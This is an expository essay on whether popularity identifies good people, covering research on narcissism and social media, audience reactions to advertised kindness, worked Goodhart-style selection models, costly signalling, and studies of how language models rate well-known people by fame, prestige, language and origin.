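The evidence on narcissism, a personality trait that involves an inflated self-image and efforts to maintain it, is more direct. McCain and Campbell (2018), in *Narcissism and Social Media Use*, combined the results of 62 samples. Grandiose narcissism, the outgoing and callous form, correlated at 0.20 with the number of friends or followers, based on 24 samples and 10,079 people. It also correlated with posting more updates (0.18) and more pictures of oneself (0.14). The few studies of vulnerable narcissism, a more anxious and withdrawn form, showed no reliable link with any of these.

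With a correlation of 0.20, the number of friends a person has is a poor guide to how narcissistic they are. If both measures followed bell curves, about 56 per cent of people with more friends than average would also be more narcissistic than average, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. The correlation was much stronger in Russian samples (0.56), but these came from a single paper.

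Most of the studies relied on Facebook users reporting their own friend counts. A Facebook friendship needs one person to send a request and the other to accept it, so a high count may show that someone sends many requests. McCain and Campbell suggest that extraversion could explain part of the link between narcissism and friend counts. The samples also consisted largely of students and other ordinary users, and a link found among people with a few hundred friends may not hold for accounts with ten million followers. The finding is still a reason for caution, because narcissism, the one trait this research connects with higher counts, is hardly one a learner should copy.

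### How audiences punish advertised kindness

However, audiences are not easily fooled by people who show off their goodness. In *The Braggart's Dilemma*, Berman, Levine and colleagues (2015) asked 201 Americans to imagine walking past a food bank's collection with a colleague called Jeff. Some read that Jeff gave $20, while others read nothing about a gift. They then saw a Facebook post in which Jeff either mentioned donating $20 or said he was going to his favourite restaurant, and rated his altruism on a seven-point scale using traits such as moral, sincere and selfish (which counted against him).

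| What participants knew before the post | Jeff posts about the restaurant | Jeff posts about his donation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a donation | 4.63 | 5.38 |
| That he had given $20 | 5.72 | 5.24 |

The post made people who had not known about the gift think better of Jeff, and those who had known think worse of him. The second group learned only that he wanted credit for it. Students gave almost the same ratings when Jeff wore a button about his donation instead of posting about it. This is the dilemma in the title: a good deed earns no credit if nobody hears about it, but announcing it makes people suspect the motive. The problem is specific to kindness, since an academic who boasts about a research prize may annoy people, but they don't conclude that he is worse at research.

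People sometimes judge a good deed done for gain more harshly than no good deed at all. *Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) described a man who volunteers for hours every week at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Participants rated his morality at 4.75 out of 9 if she worked at a homeless shelter and at 5.62 if she worked at a coffee shop, although his motive was the same and the shelter presumably needed him more. Those who read both versions rated the two men about equally. Newman and Cain think that people compare the shelter volunteer with someone who helps for the right reasons, but don't think to make that comparison for the coffee-shop volunteer. In another experiment, people rated a businessman's self-interested donation to charity more highly when reminded that he could have spent the money on advertising instead.

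This reaction can cost charities donations. In one of Newman and Cain's experiments, participants imagined running a charity and chose between two fundraisers. On average, they would give up about $173,000 in donations to avoid the one who took a share of the proceeds. Participants who imagined running a company would give up about $59,000 to avoid him.

In *Social Rewards Protection Theory*, Hafenbrädl (2026) repeated the shelter experiment with 798 people and got a similar result (4.63 against 5.33). The difference disappeared when the man told the woman at the start that he was there only to date her. Hafenbrädl argues that people reserve praise, trust and status for those who sacrifice something to help others, and treat anyone else who claims these rewards as a cheat. In a second scenario, a resort owner who had cleaned a polluted beach only to attract tourists scored 7.56 if he kept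 quiet about it and 6.68 if he advertised it. In a third experiment, people who helped others to win praise, liking, trust or status scored lower than people who had just bought two novels or gone for a hike.

People can lose popularity for doing good as well as for boasting about it, and their motive does not always matter. *No good deed goes unpunished*, a review of the social costs of helping, notes that people sometimes dislike those who offer help, and that players in laboratory games sometimes punish generous players.

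### Why the penalty is weaker online

In these experiments people marked the helper down when they already knew about his good deed, or when the researchers told them that his motive was selfish. Followers of a stranger's account usually don't know about the deed beforehand or what motivated it. They are like the participants who first learned of Jeff's $20 donation from his post, and who thought better of him for it. Helpers in Hafenbrädl's third experiment were also rated well when the description gave no motive. A glossy video with music may arouse more suspicion than one line of text, so Jeff's ratings may overstate how favorably people judge influencers. But even participants who had watched Jeff donate and then saw him boast rated him higher than those who knew of no gift (5.24 against 4.63).

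People can also learn to boast with less risk. People who had seen Jeff give rated him at 5.51 when his post urged readers to donate too, 4.95 when it only announced the gift, and 5.80 when he said nothing about it. *How to Share Prosocial Behavior without Being Considered a Braggart?* reports that thanking an organiser or sponsor makes the person who posts more likeable. Both are decent things to do, and an honest volunteer might do them without thinking, but someone who wants to seem good has more reason to study them.

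Many people would rather keep quiet about the good they do. Leventry, writing for Cornell University, describes research by Jerry Richardson and colleagues in which people expected to feel worse about reporting their own good deeds than they thought others would. Any count of likes will leave out those who stay silent for this reason, along with the exemplars who shun admiration.

### Two gifts of $20

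Suppose Maria and Daniel each give $20 to a food bank, and the same five volunteers know about both gifts. Maria tells nobody else. Daniel films himself handing over the money and posts the video, which the volunteers and 10,000 strangers watch. Of the strangers, 600 like it, 150 start to follow him and 90 leave comments calling him a show-off. The audience figures are invented, but the ratings below are the ones participants gave Jeff.

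| What someone might count | Maria | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Money given | $20 | $20 |
| People who know about the gift | 5 | 10,005 |
| Likes | 0 | 600 |
| New followers | 0 | 150 |
| Comments | 0 | 90 |
| Average altruism rating by the volunteers | 5.72 | 5.24 |
| Average altruism rating by the strangers | 4.63 | 5.38 |

The volunteers think Maria is the more generous of the two. The strangers would choose Daniel, because as far as they know she gave nothing. Averaging all 10,005 ratings gives 5.38 for Daniel and 4.63 for Maria, because five volunteers barely affect an average that includes so many strangers.

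Counts of likes and followers leave out Daniel's critics, just as the machine design left out the hospital donor's. The comments record disapproval, but a program that only adds up responses would count all 90 in his favour. If the platform shows posts with many responses to more people, his critics' comments will also bring him new viewers, some of whom will like the video.

Daniel may still have done more good. If 30 viewers follow his example, the food bank gets another $600. Berman and colleagues found no clear sign that Jeff's posts made people more willing to donate, but Richardson and colleagues cite more recent research suggesting that stories about one's own giving do increase donations. Daniel might have hated being filmed and done it to encourage others to give. The volunteers who marked him down were guessing at his motive and could be wrong.

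Daniel and Maria each gave $20, so the gift alone doesn't distinguish them. Someone who wanted to learn from one of them would do better to ask the food bank's treasurer whether Daniel gave anything before he had followers and how often Maria gives.

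## A worked calculation of selecting people by popularity

Daniel's 150 new followers came partly from his gift and partly from his video, but the follower count doesn't show how much each contributed. In a simple model, both contributions are known because whoever builds it sets them. The model below uses invented values, so it doesn't estimate how real people become famous. It helps identify which facts would make choosing people by popularity work well, badly, or worse than choosing at random.

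Each person has a goodness score V, a self-promotion score S and some luck, written ε. Popularity is a weighted sum of the three:

P = aV + bS + ε

V and S both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so someone with V = 1 is better than about 84 per cent of people. At first the two scores are independent, so self-promoters are on average neither better nor worse than anyone else. Luck also follows a bell curve, with an average of 0 and a variance of 0.5. Each unit of goodness adds a to a person's popularity, and each unit of self-promotion adds b. Both weights start at 0.5.

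### The most popular 1 per cent

The variances of independent quantities add up, once each is multiplied by the square of its weight:

Var(P) = a² + b² + 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1

The correlation between popularity and goodness is then

Corr(P, V) = a / √Var(P) = 0.5 / 1 = 0.50

On any bell curve, the top 1 per cent average 2.665 standard deviations above the mean. If someone selects the most popular 1 per cent, their average goodness is that figure times the correlation:

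0.50 × 2.665 = 1.33

A person with this score is better than about 91 per cent of the population, which is a good result for such a crude method. But the method selects for self-promotion just as strongly, because S has the same weight as V and also averages 1.33 on the list. Most of the best people are also missing, since the list includes only about 13 per cent of the 1 per cent with the highest V.

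### Adding a prize

Now suppose that everyone on the list will receive money, invitations and a film about their life. People with a talent for self-promotion put more work into it, and b triples to 1.5:

Var(P) = 0.25 + 2.25 + 0.5 = 3

Corr(P, V) = 0.5 / √3 = 0.29

average V = 0.29 × 2.665 = 0.77

average S = (1.5 / √3) × 2.665 = 2.31

Everyone is as good as before, and goodness still adds as much to a person's popularity. But popularity now varies much more from person to person, and all the extra variation comes from self-promotion. About 21 per cent of the people on the list are now worse than the average person, up from 6 per cent.

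Economists have a standard reason to expect b to rise when popularity is rewarded more. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, describe someone's visible action as x = η + mβγ. Here η is her natural action, what she would do anyway, γ is her ability to game the system, β is how strongly the reward depends on x, and m is how easy x is to manipulate. In the popularity model, S corresponds to γ and b to mβ, so a reward three times as sensitive to popularity would triple b. Their *Muddled Information* concludes more generally that higher stakes reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. In the example, tripling b raises the correlation between popularity and self-promotion from 0.50 to 0.87.

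The damage comes from differences in how well people promote themselves. If everyone did so equally well, they would all gain the same popularity and their ranking would not change.

Frankel and Kartik recommend making the reward depend less on the data than the data seem to justify. In their numerical example, natural actions and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated, and m = 1. A designer who ignores gaming would choose β = 1. If she keeps re-estimating β as people adapt, she ends up at about 0.68. The most accurate choice is 0.59, because a weaker incentive reduces gaming and so improves the data. But she would then be tempted to raise β to 0.74 because the data were better, which would bring the gaming back. A foundation that rewards admired people would similarly have to keep its prize modest even in years when the list looked excellent, which is harder if it competes with other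 foundations for attention.

### Good people who avoid publicity

The calculation so far has treated goodness and self-promotion as independent, but exemplars often shun admiration. Hoffman, Hilbe and Nowak (2018) offer an explanation using a mathematical game in which people can hide a good deed. Donors who hide a gift lose the approval of most of the public, but a few close observers may still find out and think more highly of them for not seeking credit. The best donors gain by hiding their gifts if they care enough about those observers, or if the gifts are likely enough to come to light anyway. Middling donors do better by announcing theirs. Selecting people by their announcements in this game would therefore pick out the middling donors and miss many of the best.

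Suppose, then, that V and S have a correlation ρ of −0.4. This adds a term to both formulas:

Var(P) = a² + b² + 2abρ + 0.5

Corr(P, V) = (a + bρ) / √Var(P)

Before the prize, the variance is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the correlation is (0.5 − 0.2) / √0.8 = 0.34. The list's average goodness is +0.89. After the prize, the variance is 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 and the correlation is (0.5 − 0.6) / √2.4 = −0.06. The list's average goodness falls to −0.17.

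| Situation | Correlation of P with V | Average V on the list | Average S on the list | Share of the list worse than the average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V and S independent, no prize | 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 6% |
| V and S independent, prize | 0.29 | 0.77 | 2.31 | 21% |
| Good people avoid publicity, no prize | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 17% |
| Good people avoid publicity, prize | −0.06 | −0.17 | 2.24 | 57% |

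In the last row, choosing the most popular people is slightly worse than choosing at random, which would give an average of 0. Goodness still makes each person more popular, but good people promote themselves less, and after the prize this lowers their popularity by more than their goodness raises it. Choosing by popularity becomes worse than choosing at random when a + bρ falls below zero, which in this example happens when b exceeds 1.25.

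*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves that, for bell curves, selecting for ever higher values of a measure also raises the goal if the goal varies more than the error in the measure. This holds even when the goal and the error are negatively related. The example doesn't meet that condition, because goodness contributes a variance of 0.25 to popularity, while self-promotion and luck together contribute 0.75 before the prize and 2.75 after it.

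### Comparing famous people with one another

Selection also changes how goodness and self-promotion appear to be related. Go back to the version in which they are independent and there is no prize. Two women are equally popular, but one promotes herself constantly and the other hardly at all. The quieter one must have got her popularity from somewhere else, either from goodness or from luck. In symbols, the best estimate of a person's goodness, given her popularity and self-promotion, is

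E[V | P, S] = a(P − bS) / (a² + 0.5)

If both women have P = 2.5, the estimate is 1.67 for the one with S = 0 and 1.00 for the one with S = 2. Among the top 1 per cent, the correlation between V and S is −0.29, although it is zero in the population. After the prize, it is −0.41.

In this model, famous people who promoted themselves more tend to be less good only because the group was selected by fame. A biographer who studied only famous people might wrongly conclude that self-promotion corrupts people, or that goodness makes them modest. Someone choosing between two equally famous candidates should still prefer the one who did less to become famous. The same reasoning favours the candidate who had less luck, if it is possible to tell.

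### Luck with a heavy tail

Extreme luck is very rare if luck follows a bell curve, but one video can make a person famous overnight. To show how much this matters, the calculation below leaves out self-promotion and treats popularity as goodness plus luck. In one version, luck follows a bell curve with the same spread as goodness. In the other, luck has a heavy tail, and the chance that it exceeds x is 1/x² for any x of 1 or more. One person in a hundred then has luck above 10, while goodness above 10 practically never occurs.

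| Who is selected | Average V, bell-curve luck | Average V, heavy-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular 10% | 1.24 | 0.72 |
| Most popular 1% | 1.88 | 0.20 |
| Most popular 0.01% | 2.80 | 0.02 |

With bell-curve luck, stricter selection finds better people. With heavy-tailed luck, the most popular tenth are fairly good, but the most popular ten-thousandth are almost indistinguishable from everyone else. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result, which they developed for the training of language models. If errors are independent of the goal and have a much heavier tail, then

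E[V | P ≥ t] → E[V] as t grows

so extreme selection leaves V at its population average. The blog post that grew into their paper, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, explains why. On a bell curve, each further step outwards is rarer than the last, so the easiest way to reach a very high total is to have a fair amount of both goodness and luck. With a heavy tail, one enormous stroke of luck is the likelier route, and it leaves no need for unusual goodness.

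One reader of the post objected to the word "catastrophic", since the outcome is no worse than not selecting at all. That outcome would still be bad for a list of exemplars, because learners would be imitating average people while believing them to be the best.

Other readers thought it implausible that errors would be independent of the goal, and Kwa and colleagues agree that this assumption probably fails in practice. In their example, errors average zero at every level of goodness and have no heavy tail, but reputations are unreliable for people within one standard deviation of average goodness and accurate for everyone else. The very highest reputations then belong to people of roughly average goodness, because only they can be greatly overrated. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a worse case, in which errors have a heavy tail and tend to be largest for people who score lowest on the goal.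 As selection gets stricter, the average score of those selected falls towards the lowest possible value.

None of this follows just from a few people having enormous followings. Goodness and luck may multiply a person's followers instead of adding to them. They would then add on a logarithmic scale, where each step means ten times as many followers, and luck may follow a bell curve on that scale. Changing the scale does not change anyone's rank, so the same people would be selected, and they would be as good as the bell-curve column suggests. The result depends on the tail of luck on whichever scale luck adds to goodness.

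### When scoring makes people better

In the popularity model, people respond to a prize only by promoting themselves, but in reality they might also respond by doing more good. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) shows when a scoring rule can lead people to put their effort into real improvement.

The main example is a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. An hour of cheating adds 3 units to the test score, an hour of copying answers adds 3 to the homework score, and an hour of study adds 2 to both. Dishonesty raises either score faster than studying does. But to match one hour of study on both scores, the student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all. If the teacher balances the weights of the test and the homework correctly, studying is the student's best choice.

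If cheating and copying each added 5 units an hour, 48 minutes split between them would raise the student's scores as much as an hour of study. No grading rule that rewards higher scores could then get him to study. The general test is whether a person can replace the desired effort with a mixture of other efforts that takes less time and leaves every score at least as high.

When popularity is the only score, the test is hard to pass because an hour of kindness must add at least as much popularity as an hour of publicity. Daniel's video probably fails it. A second score that publicity barely affects, such as reports from people who use the food bank, could change the result. Kleinberg and Raghavan similarly suggest that a restaurant review site could combine ratings with the number of visitors. An owner can pay for fake reviews or fake visits, but better food improves both measures.

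Models of strategic classification often assume that people know the scoring rule and respond to it in the best possible way. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) drops part of this assumption by considering people who may not fully understand the rule or what affects their scores. This seems more realistic, since few volunteers could say what makes a person popular.

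Even a good scoring rule may produce kind acts without producing kind people. A food bank benefits either way, but the difference matters when choosing exemplars. Bénabou and Tirole argue in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* that rewards, including a better image, create doubt about why people do good. This doubt can reduce how much good they do, or even outweigh the incentive. A prize for visiting the sick could attract more visitors but make it harder to tell who would have come without it.

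### Displays that remain informative

A display of a quality can stay informative even when everyone wants the prize, if the display is easier for people who have the quality than for people who lack it. This is the central idea of costly signalling, which the economist Michael Spence introduced in the 1970s.

Suppose the prize is worth 10 units to everyone, and a year of weekly hospice visits takes 1 unit of effort for a caring person and 3 for an indifferent one. If the prize requires five years of visits, the caring person puts in 5 units and gains 10, while the indifferent person would have to put in 15 and so doesn't visit. Anyone who completes the five years is therefore caring. If the prize doubles to 20, five years is no longer enough, because the indifferent person would now gain by visiting. The requirement would have to rise to seven years, which would take him 21 units of effort.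 Making a video takes both people about the same effort, so no required number of videos could separate them.

*Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that an honest signal can cost its sender nothing, or even benefit her, as long as she would not gain by exaggerating. The hospice visitor may enjoy her visits, and they would still be good evidence about her if an indifferent person would find them a burden. People often summarise this theory as the claim that signals are honest because they are costly. Biologists call that version the Handicap Principle, and *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) argues that it is wrong.

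This also explains why a large gift can be weak evidence. A billionaire gives up a million dollars more easily than a nurse gives up a hundred, so the gift may be better evidence of his wealth than of his generosity. A display can also separate people by the wrong quality. Weekly visits, for example, are easier for a retired person than for someone with two jobs, however caring each of them is.

### What to measure

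The worst row of the first table depends mainly on whether a + bρ is above or below zero. Estimating this sum requires data on ordinary people as well as famous ones, because a sample of celebrities alone would show the misleading negative relation between goodness and self-promotion.

A researcher could take a random sample of adults, count their followers, record how often they publicise their own good deeds, and have eight acquaintances rate each person's character. The average of eight such ratings would have a reliability of about 0.72, judging by how well acquaintances agreed in the North Carolina study. Even if the ratings had no other fault, this would reduce a true correlation of 0.50 between popularity and goodness to about 0.42 (0.50 × √0.72), so the researcher would need to correct for it. She would also need to add famous people deliberately, since a random sample of 1,000 adults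 would probably include nobody with a million followers.

The response to a prize is harder to measure because it doesn't exist until somebody offers one. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes an experiment that dealt with a similar problem, using 1,557 people in Kenya. An app recorded how participants used their phones, and the researchers offered them randomly assigned payments for changing particular habits, such as making more calls. The results showed how hard each habit was to manipulate. Participants could change outgoing calls and messages more easily than incoming ones, and text messages more easily than calls.

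The researchers then offered money to participants whom the app judged to have traits such as high income or intelligence. Standard scoring rules became 23 per cent less accurate on average when participants knew how the rules worked. Rules that took into account how hard manipulation was lost only about 8 per cent of their accuracy.

Researchers could run a comparable experiment on popularity by offering randomly chosen people a reward for gaining followers or for collecting praise from former colleagues. Judging by the results for incoming calls, praise that depends on other people's free choices should be harder to produce on demand than posts about oneself. Björkegren and colleagues could check the app's guesses about intelligence against a puzzle test, but the best available check on goodness is acquaintances' reports, and a prize would give candidates a reason to influence those acquaintances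 also.

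## How language models judge 3,991 well-known people

A language model can describe almost any public figure in seconds, whereas interviewing eight acquaintances of every candidate would take months. For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages, and then had each model judge the attitude expressed in its own description. *npj Artificial Intelligence* has since published the study, as Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 1.5, are now about two years old, and their makers have replaced them.

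### How people got onto the list

The names came from Pantheon, a database of almost 89,000 notable people drawn from Wikipedia. Buyl and colleagues removed anyone born before 1850 or dead before 1920, and anyone without a Wikipedia summary in all six official languages of the United Nations (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). They then gave everyone left a popularity score:

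score = ln(L) + ln(v) − ln(CV)

L is the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on the person, and v is the number of page views outside the English edition. CV measures how unevenly those views are spread over time, so steady attention counts for more than a single burst.

The researchers set lower minimum scores for occupations that were more likely to divide opinion or rarer in the database. Social activists, diplomats and political scientists had no minimum, politicians and soldiers needed 13, and writers, judges and business people needed 15. The scale is logarithmic, so with articles in 20 editions and a CV of 1, a politician would need about 22,000 page views and a writer about 163,000.

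The list therefore reflects popularity on Wikipedia, adjusted to include more controversial people. That suits a study of ideology, but it leaves out people who aren't well known, such as a woman who cooks for her sick neighbour.

### Edward Snowden in two stages

In the first stage, the researchers asked each model to tell them about a person, without mentioning morality or politics. Claude described Edward Snowden as a former contractor for the US National Security Agency who became famous in 2013 for leaking classified information about surveillance programmes, and wrote that his revelations had started a global debate about privacy.

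In the second stage, the researchers gave Claude its own description of Snowden in a new conversation, said that "someone" had written it, and asked what the writer probably thought of him. Claude chose "neutral" from five answers ranging from "very negative" to "very positive". This counts as 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale that the researchers used for their averages.

Asking indirectly helps because models often answer direct questions about their opinions inconsistently. It is also closer to how people use models, since many users ask who somebody is but few ask for answers to a political questionnaire. The researchers checked each description against Wikipedia to make sure the model had not confused the person with someone else.

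But the rating measures the tone of a text, which is only loosely connected with moral goodness. A description of a general may sound positive because he won battles. Each model also graded its own descriptions, so a high score could come from a positive description or from lenient grading. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) avoids the self-grading problem by having one model grade what all the others write about American judges, journalists and Western leaders. A single grader has biases too, but they are the same for every model.

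### Differences by language, country and company

To compare ideologies, the team gave each person tags such as support for human rights or criticism of China, then averaged the ratings for each of the 61 tags. One dimension, running roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7 per cent of the variation between combinations of model and language. Ratings from prompts in English, French and Spanish were towards the progressive end.

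In those three languages, the models gave relatively favourable descriptions of people associated with human rights, equality, minorities and the environment. In Arabic, they were comparatively positive about advocates of free markets. In Chinese, they were relatively positive about people who supported China and very negative about its critics. In Russian, they favoured people critical of the West.

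The country where a model was made similarly affected its ratings. Western models rated people associated with peace, human rights and equality relatively favourably, and models from Arab countries differed most from the rest. The differences were largest when models answered in the language of the country where they were made. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models rated Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders more favourably.

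Models from different companies in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini rated people with progressive values more positively, while xAI's Grok gave better ratings to those who stressed national sovereignty and central authority. In China, Alibaba's model looked more international than Baidu's.

How highly a model rates a person depends on the language of the question and on who built the model. But these differences are relative, and Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the effects may be fairly small in isolation. The averages for each language also do not cover exactly the same models, because the team tested each model only in languages it supported. The study cannot show whether the differences come from the training text or from later decisions by the companies, because the companies have published too little about how they built their models.

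A person compiling a list of exemplars could easily miss these differences between models. If she asks an American model in English about a jailed dissident, she gets a fluent, apparently neutral paragraph and no sign that another model would have described the dissident less favorably.

### What newer models add

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole study with the models of 2026. The closest recent work on language is about political opinions instead of people. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave a 62-item political questionnaire to five models, including GPT-5.2, in English, Spanish and French. Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the order of the two models in four or five of the ten possible pairs, though some of the models were already close together in English.

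The differences persisted when the team used independent translations, so a badly translated questionnaire does not explain them. But the size of a shift, and sometimes its direction, changed with the wording. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also cite a study that found very few differences across five Western European languages. The general finding that language matters is therefore better supported than specific claims, such as that Spanish moves a particular model to the left.

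The effect of a model's origin is also less certain than Buyl's results suggest. In *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, Peterson (2024) told six models about things a user intended to do, such as campaigning for a candidate, and recorded whether they replied with praise or criticism. He found no evidence that models favoured leaders from their own country. Both results may be right, since a model can describe a foreign leader coolly without discouraging someone from supporting him. Peterson also found that when users mentioned news sources, a source's trustworthiness explained the praise and criticism better than its politics did. Similarly, some apparent ideology in a model's judgments of people might be a response to those people's records.

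### Whether fame raises the rating

Buyl and colleagues used popularity only to choose the names on their list, all of them well known, and did not test whether better-known people get better ratings. Their data are public, and Pantheon supplies the popularity figures, so someone else could combine the two to test this.

The simplest analysis would check whether people with higher popularity scores also received higher ratings. It would have to compare people with similar occupations, because the thresholds include little-known activists but only quite famous novelists. Otherwise, a difference between activists and novelists could look like an effect of fame. It would also have to account for country, date of birth and political views. Even then, a positive result could mean that admirable people become famous rather than that fame raises models' ratings.

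A better test would compare each person with herself, using page views from each language edition:

rating(p, m, l) = person(p) + respondent(m, l) + β × ln(views(p, l)) + γ × home(p, l) + error

Here p is the person, m the model and l the language. person(p) accounts for everything about someone that stays the same in every language, including how good they are. respondent(m, l) allows for models that generally describe people more warmly in one language than in another, and home(p, l) marks the language of the person's own country. If β is positive, models describe the same person more warmly in languages where more people have looked them up.

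Fame, like press coverage, might go with both strongly positive and strongly negative feelings, pushing ratings towards both ends of the scale without changing the average. The analysis should therefore also test whether fame moves ratings further from neutral.

No published study seems to have done any of this. Even the least-known people in the dataset have articles in six languages, so no formula can use it to compare the famous with the obscure. Invented people would work better for that comparison. A researcher could describe a nurse's conduct in identical words each time, add that either two hundred or two million people have heard of her, and ask models to rate her honesty. No published study appears to have tried this either.

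There is good evidence that models' answers at least reflect who is famous. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, used the OLMo models, whose makers publish all 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of the training text. They counted how often the text mentioned each of 400 people, then asked the models which of two people was more popular and ranked the people by the answers. The larger model's ranking correlated at 0.84 with the number of mentions.

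That figure is inflated because half of the 400 people were the most often mentioned in a sample of 5,000 and half were the least. The correlation was 0.60 among the most-mentioned people and only 0.14 among the least-mentioned. The models could distinguish famous people from obscure ones but could barely rank the obscure ones. The questions were also about popularity, so the results do not show that models rate people more favorably when they appear more often in the training data.

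*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on factual multiple-choice questions. When the models answered wrongly, they tended to choose a popular option, as measured by Wikipedia page views. If this carries over to questions about who did a good deed, a model that doesn't know the answer may credit someone famous.

In *Characterizing Bias* (2025), however, models choosing between names from mainland China and Taiwan favoured one region or the other, and the popularity of the names did not explain this preference.

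### The same sentence with a different name

Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, ran a controlled experiment with the names of 1,319 politicians and 450 sentences, mostly from European news. They put each name into each sentence and asked seven models whether the sentence was positive, negative or neutral about that person. Because only the name changed, the answer for a given sentence should be the same for every politician. One sentence describes someone who "has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict".

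The researchers measured inconsistency by entropy, which is zero if a sentence gets the same answer with every name. If 90 per cent of names got "positive" and 10 per cent got "neutral", the entropy would be 0.47 bits. All seven models were inconsistent in all six languages tested. They read the same sentences as more favourable to left-wing and centrist politicians than to those on the right and far right. The bias was stronger in larger models, and stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Arabic, Chinese and Russian.

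When the team replaced the politicians with invented people of the same sex, age and country, most of the bias disappeared. Small differences remained, such as slightly higher scores for women's names than for men's (+0.03 against −0.01). So the bias came mainly from what the models had learned about particular politicians, which changed how they scored unrelated sentences.

In the second stage of the Snowden method, the model is supposed to judge only the description it is given, but the description contains Snowden's name. The rating may therefore reflect the model's associations with him as well as the description's tone. This matters less for measuring the model's overall attitude than for working out where that attitude comes from.

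*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) varied the supposed author of a statement instead of its subject. The models gave similar judgments when no source was named. When the same statements were attributed to a Chinese person, every model's agreement with them fell. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, showed an especially large drop, so these biases do not always favour a model's own country.

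### Harvard, Yale and a broken iPad

Prestige measurably affects how models judge scientific work. For *Prestige over merit* (2025), Howell, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini act as editor and reviewer for ten papers from a leading journal. They gave each paper invented authors from Harvard, Stanford or one of two much less prestigious universities in the same states, and collected 402,500 responses.

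Papers with named authors were recommended for rejection 1.7 percentage points less often than the same papers without names, a difference equal to about a quarter of the average rejection rate. Papers from the less prestigious universities got lower quality scores in every field. Prestige had a weaker effect on the decision to reject, and most of that effect was not statistically significant under stricter tests.

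*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Howell and colleagues, 2025), the study closest to a test of fame, used more than 1,000 economics papers. It found that models favoured papers by well-known economists, men and people at elite institutions. This shows that a well-known name can raise a model's rating of a paper it could have judged on its merits, but not that the model would also rate a famous economist as more honest.

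Howell and colleagues also cite an audit of nine models in which biases that barely appeared in the final ratings reappeared in the probabilities behind them. Training may have taught the models to give fairer answers without removing the underlying preference. If so, a researcher who looks only at final ratings could underestimate the effect of a name.

The most direct evidence on moral character itself comes from a small study of newer models, *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026). Liu asked the models to rate Lucia, a student who lends her iPad to a classmate. The classmate returns it in one version and breaks it in the other. Lucia does the same thing in both, so her character should get the same rating.

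Liu also tested prestige in two court cases. In one, either a doctor or a receptionist had stolen from patients. In the other, an expert witness came from either Yale or Ohio State, and the models rated how likely they themselves were to give a death sentence. The table shows how much each answer changed, alongside the results of earlier studies of people.

| Respondent | Lucia's character if her iPad is broken (9-point scale) | Sentence for the doctor compared with the receptionist (years) | Likelihood of death sentence with the Ohio State expert compared with Yale (10-point scale) |
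|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant | +0.9 | +0.17 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | +1.4 | −0.05 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +0.5 | +1.07 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.7 | no valid answer | no valid answer |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.9 | −0.27 | +0.1 |
| People | +0.5 | +0.67 | +1.5 |

Every model rated Lucia higher when something bad happened to her, and four of the five raised her rating by more than people did. This failure matters for choosing exemplars because they should be judged by their conduct, not their misfortunes. A model might similarly overrate a public figure whose biography emphasizes his suffering.

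The results on prestige are harder to interpret. People gave the doctor a longer sentence than the receptionist, presumably because they expected more of him. Only DeepSeek showed a clear effect in the same direction. The expert's university made less difference to models than to people, but it is not clear why more convincing testimony that a defendant was fit to stand trial should make a death sentence less likely. The smaller differences may be due to chance, since each version had only ten valid answers and results varied widely between runs.

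Models that can read images show a halo effect similar to the human one. *Beauty and the Bias* (2025) gave them photographs with and without beautification and asked them to choose between pairs of traits, such as trustworthy and untrustworthy. Averaged across models, beautification made a significant difference in 92.6 per cent of these scenarios, almost always in favour of the more attractive face.

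One remedy for name effects is to hide the name. In the sentence experiment, invented names made the models more consistent and usually a little more accurate. This works less well for famous people, who most need disguising, because a model may recognise them from what they did. GPT-4o-mini identified who wrote six of Howell's ten papers even after the names were removed, so the team had to rewrite titles and abstracts. A model would surely recognise a man who spent 27 years in prison and then became president of South Africa.

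### Einstein, Linnaeus and Hitler at the top

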